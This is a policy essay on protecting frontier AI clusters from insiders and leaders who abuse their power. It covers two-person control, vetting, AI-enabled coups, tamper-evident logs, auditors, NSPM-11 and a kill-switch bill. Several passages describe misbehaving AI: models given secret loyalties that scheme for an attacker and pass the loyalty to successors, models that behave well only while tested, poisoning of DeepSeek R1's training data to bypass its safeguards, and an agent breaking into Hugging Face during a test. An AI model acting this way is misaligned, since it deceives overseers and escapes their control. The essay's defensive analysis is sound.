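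The benefit of requiring two people also disappears if one manager appoints both. Suppose the manager has the same 5 per cent chance of being compromised as each administrator and, if compromised, will choose two accomplices. The total risk is then about 5.2 per cent, slightly worse than letting one randomly chosen administrator act alone. Two approvers also share a weakness if they work for the same contractor or rely on the same AI assistant to explain a script.

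### Covering ten posts day and night

A cluster runs 168 hours a week, so staffing ten posts with two people each takes 3,360 hours of work a week. At about 35 working hours per person, that requires 96 people, 36 more than the company has.

Hiring them would conflict with the aim of giving fewer people access. If the recruits were compromised at the same rate as the existing staff, there would be about five compromised people instead of three.

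The existing 60 people could meet most of the need with a different schedule. Forty-eight can keep one person at every post day and night, and the other 12 can provide a second person at all ten posts for 42 hours a week, roughly office hours. The company could then schedule sensitive work for those hours and keep a few people on call for emergencies. Alternatively, it could require a second person at only four of the posts. Covering those four with pairs and the other six with one person each takes about 67 people.

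### When the danger is the person in charge

All 60 administrators ultimately answer to the chief executive, so requiring two of them to agree gives little protection if both will do whatever the chief executive wants. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power over a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and the engineers who keep the power on. If enough of them refuse, the coup can fail, as one did in Venezuela in April 2002.

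AI could weaken this protection by replacing the people who might refuse. A leader with enough capable and obedient AI systems would need fewer analysts, administrators and eventually soldiers. Employees of PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, could halt oil production because Chávez had nobody else ready to do their jobs, but staff whose work AI agents already do would not have that power.

A company leader could also give a model a secret loyalty before governments and armies adopt it. Banerjee and Aarne write that with the most sophisticated kind of loyalty, the model schemes for an attacker in many situations without needing a trigger phrase. If the model helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.

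The third danger Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is exclusive access. A company's leaders can use a new model before anyone outside has it, and could assign much of a cluster to a private project. If the model were far better than anything else at hacking, planning or designing weapons, even a few months' lead could be enough for them to seize power.

This argument depends on abilities that AI may not yet have. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they might gain them soon. Exclusive access is also hard to keep while several companies have models of similar strength, and people still have to repair the hardware. But a company has to set up its controls before AI gains these abilities, because a leader who already had such AI could refuse the controls.

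A leader who needs fewer accomplices is much less likely to be reported. Suppose that inserting a secret loyalty takes eight people, each with a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 83 per cent, but it falls to 36 per cent if AI agents do the work of six of them. Both figures would be lower in practice, because a leader who fears betrayal, like the ruler in the vizier model, would pick people unlikely to talk.

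### When AI agents hold the credentials

An AI agent has no debts, passport or relatives for a background check to examine, but vetting can cover the people behind it. They include the researchers who trained the model, the administrator who grants the agent its permissions, and the people who write its instructions or read its logs. Some of them may work for another company, in which case the cluster's owner cannot vet them.

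Two agents built on the same model cannot provide two-person control, because they share the same weights and any backdoor in one is also in the other. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is compromised, the chance that both agents are compromised is also 5 per cent, rather than the 0.25 per cent it would be if the risks were independent. Using models from two companies helps, but both may have been trained on the same poisoned web pages. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator, working alone and without access to the company, placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which then allowed users to get around the model's safeguards.

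Agents are easier to check than people in one respect, because testers can put the same agent through the same temptation a thousand times and researchers can search its weights for malicious patterns. Banerjee and Aarne recommend both. They also recommend "AI control", which means monitoring the model's actions and blocking harmful ones on the assumption that it may be compromised. This is also necessary because a scheming model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

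Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked rules on what AI agents may do as the third most important AI security priority. Some of those who wrote up the results disclosed that they work for companies that sell related services, and independent reviewers checked for bias. On a cluster, such rules could require each agent to have its own credentials, valid for one task and a few hours. No agent should be able to create accounts, widen its own permissions or edit the logs, and copying the weights should still require two people.

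An AI agent broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The agent did not need a disloyal employee's help to get out of the test, so limits on its network access would have been more useful than additional background checks.

### Dividing the power to appoint

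A company can make abuse by its leaders harder by having two independent authorities each appoint a group of approvers, and requiring approval from one person in each group. Suppose the chief executive appoints 30 administrators, all of whom would obey an improper order, and a committee of the board appoints another 30, only one of whom would obey. If the system picks two of the 60 at random, there is a 26 per cent chance that both will obey. If it picks one at random from each group, the chance is 3.3 per cent.

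This works only if the committee is really independent. That independence can be fragile, as it was at Nvidia, which makes most of the processors in American training clusters. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the company had no chief compliance officer in May 2026 and that the chief executive's team reviewed compliance risks. Half of the independent directors had served 13 years or more. The board later said that a new compliance chief would report to the board, but within a week it placed the post under the chief executive.

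The board also had trouble deciding who should be chief executive. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after the board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says he returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board directly. The board may have had good reasons to take him back, but a committee that gives way to a president or a chief executive on that decision may also give way on who gets access to a cluster.

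Secure terms would help the committee's appointees resist pressure. The appointees could serve for a fixed period, and the chief executive could remove them only by giving reasons to someone outside the company. In an emergency, the chief executive could suspend a person's access at once but could not name the replacement.

### Auditors, refusals and logs

Outside auditors can check whether these rules are followed in practice. They could start by asking for a list of everyone who can approve access to the weights. The NSA could not have produced such a list for its privileged users in 2013. The auditors could then compare the list with the logs and ask who appointed each person.

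Several leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump in September 2026, promising to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The accord also calls for an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord morally binding, so a company that ignores it may lose only some goodwill. The auditors are supposed to monitor the safety of models, which does not necessarily include checking who can secretly change a model.

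*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that independent examiners work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. A resident examiner can see decisions as people make them, while a yearly auditor mostly sees documents. However, an examiner who needs wide access is another insider to vet, and one who spends years at a company may start to see its problems as normal. Rotating examiners regularly would reduce the second risk, but new examiners would know less about the cluster.

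Protected refusal means that an employee who refuses a suspicious order keeps their job while someone independent reviews the order. Congress is considering several AI bills, including the American Leadership in AI Act, which would support whistleblowers. But reporting misconduct afterwards is less useful here than refusing beforehand, because it may be impossible to remove a secret loyalty from a model once it is in wide use.

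The right to refuse needs limits, because a dishonest employee can claim it too. Terry Childs locked others out of San Francisco's network and said he was protecting it from unqualified managers. A sensible rule would let an administrator decline to act but not lock anyone else out. The request and the administrator's reasons would then go to an outside reviewer, who would have a deadline to decide. This rule would not have protected Childs, but it would protect an engineer who refused to hide an unexplained change to a model.

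Auditors and reviewers need records that the chief executive cannot rewrite. One way to protect a log is to give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes every later code. If an outside organisation receives the newest code every few minutes, the company cannot alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch or switch off the log without leaving a gap. The outside organisation does not have to see any secrets, because the codes reveal nothing useful about the entries.

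Such a log is useful mainly because it makes orders traceable. An executive who wants to alter a model secretly has to use the logged system or persuade someone else, who might refuse, to build a way around it. The log cannot record in-person conversations or reveal a hidden instruction in an approved training file.

### Delay and capture

The usual objection to these controls is that they slow everything down, but the cost of a delay is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose an idle processor costs $2 an hour and an extra administrator costs $300,000 a year. Hiring 36 more administrators to keep pairs on duty around the clock would cost $10.8 million a year. If a cluster of 10,000 processors sits idle for half an hour while someone on call responds, the delay costs $10,000, so waiting is cheaper unless it happens more than about 1,080 times a year. For a cluster of 100,000 processors, that threshold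 falls to about 108 times a year, or twice a week. The largest clusters can therefore justify the extra staff on cost alone, while smaller ones can usually rely on someone on call.

Delays from requiring two people to approve an action do the most harm when the system is under attack. Letting one person stop a run or cut a network connection avoids most of this harm, because the actions that still need two people are rarely urgent. A rival that skips all the controls will still move a little faster, which is an argument for applying them to every large developer.

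Capture is harder to deal with. It happens when the people or companies under supervision gain control of the supervisor, or when a political leader takes it over and uses it for other purposes. A company can choose auditors who depend on its fees, as Microsoft chose and paid Kratos. A government can do more harm, because it can appoint the examiners, decide who passes vetting and punish companies that object.

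In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that governments will inevitably take more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. He warns that trusting this process blindly could leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and calls for security measures that also spread power. This concern applies to the cluster, where moving the chief executive's powers to a single official would leave the same weakness in place and give those powers to someone who also commands police and prosecutors.

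### Help and orders from Washington

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave several of those agencies until 3 October to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies' help may include vetting staff, testing defences and sharing intelligence about threats.

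Government help with vetting would fill a gap, because a company cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts. Khawam and Schnabel wrote in Just Security that this help would be particularly valuable for keeping foreign employees on frontier work. But the partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum lists vetting only as something they may include. A company that accepts the help also gives the government influence over whom it hires. The company should therefore make the final decision itself, and someone outside the executive branch should be able to review an adverse finding.

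NSPM-11 also limits companies' power over the military. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

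The rule makes sense as protection against a company administrator or chief executive who might switch off a military system during a war. It would also forbid a company from making secret changes, although a rule alone cannot detect them. But it removes a possible check on the government. If a president used a model unlawfully, the company could not cut off access without the same government's permission. Military staff could still refuse to help, but there may be fewer of them if AI does more of the work.

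The memorandum requires agencies to respect the Constitution and civil liberties and holds commanders responsible for doing so. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses such language as "lip service". The memorandum supports this criticism in one respect. It gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so an engineer who refused an unlawful request could not rely on it for protection.

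The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. The bill is compatible with NSPM-11 because the government would be giving the order, but together the two would let the government decide both when an AI system must stop and when it must keep running. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would not cover a model that a company's leaders kept for themselves.

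### Four ways to supervise the companies

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) studied seven regimes that the United States uses to make companies in other dangerous industries follow security rules, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. They found that the regimes needed a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties. When one of these was weak, more companies failed to comply. The researchers then rated four options for AI.

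| Option | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies | Main pressure on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | Heavy | Penalties or suspension of operations |
| Authorisation to supply the government | Medium | Medium | Medium | Loss of authorisation |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light | Public loss of certification |
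| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Light | Market forces only |

The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried these options on frontier AI companies. Still, they suggest that the vetting help in NSPM-11, which is voluntary, will do little at companies that do not want it. NSPM-11's contract rule applies more pressure, but only to companies that want to sell to the government.

For abuse from the top, government-enforced standards have two advantages that the table leaves out. Mitch and colleagues include in-person inspections and whistleblower protection in that option but not in the other three. An inspector with legal powers can also question a chief executive, which a company's own security staff may be afraid to do. But the table rates security, compliance and burden, not the danger that a government will misuse the regime. The power to suspend a company's operations makes government-enforced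 standards effective, but a president who wanted to control the company would also find that power the most useful.

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility, not as a private business decision. They are right that the companies should not decide alone, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a stolen or altered model. But putting the president in charge does not protect against a president who wants to misuse the model, and the next president could cancel any measure made by memorandum. Congress could make such measures last longer by writing them into law. It could also require inspectors to report to Congress and the president at the same time, so that neither the White House nor a chief executive could suppress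 the findings.
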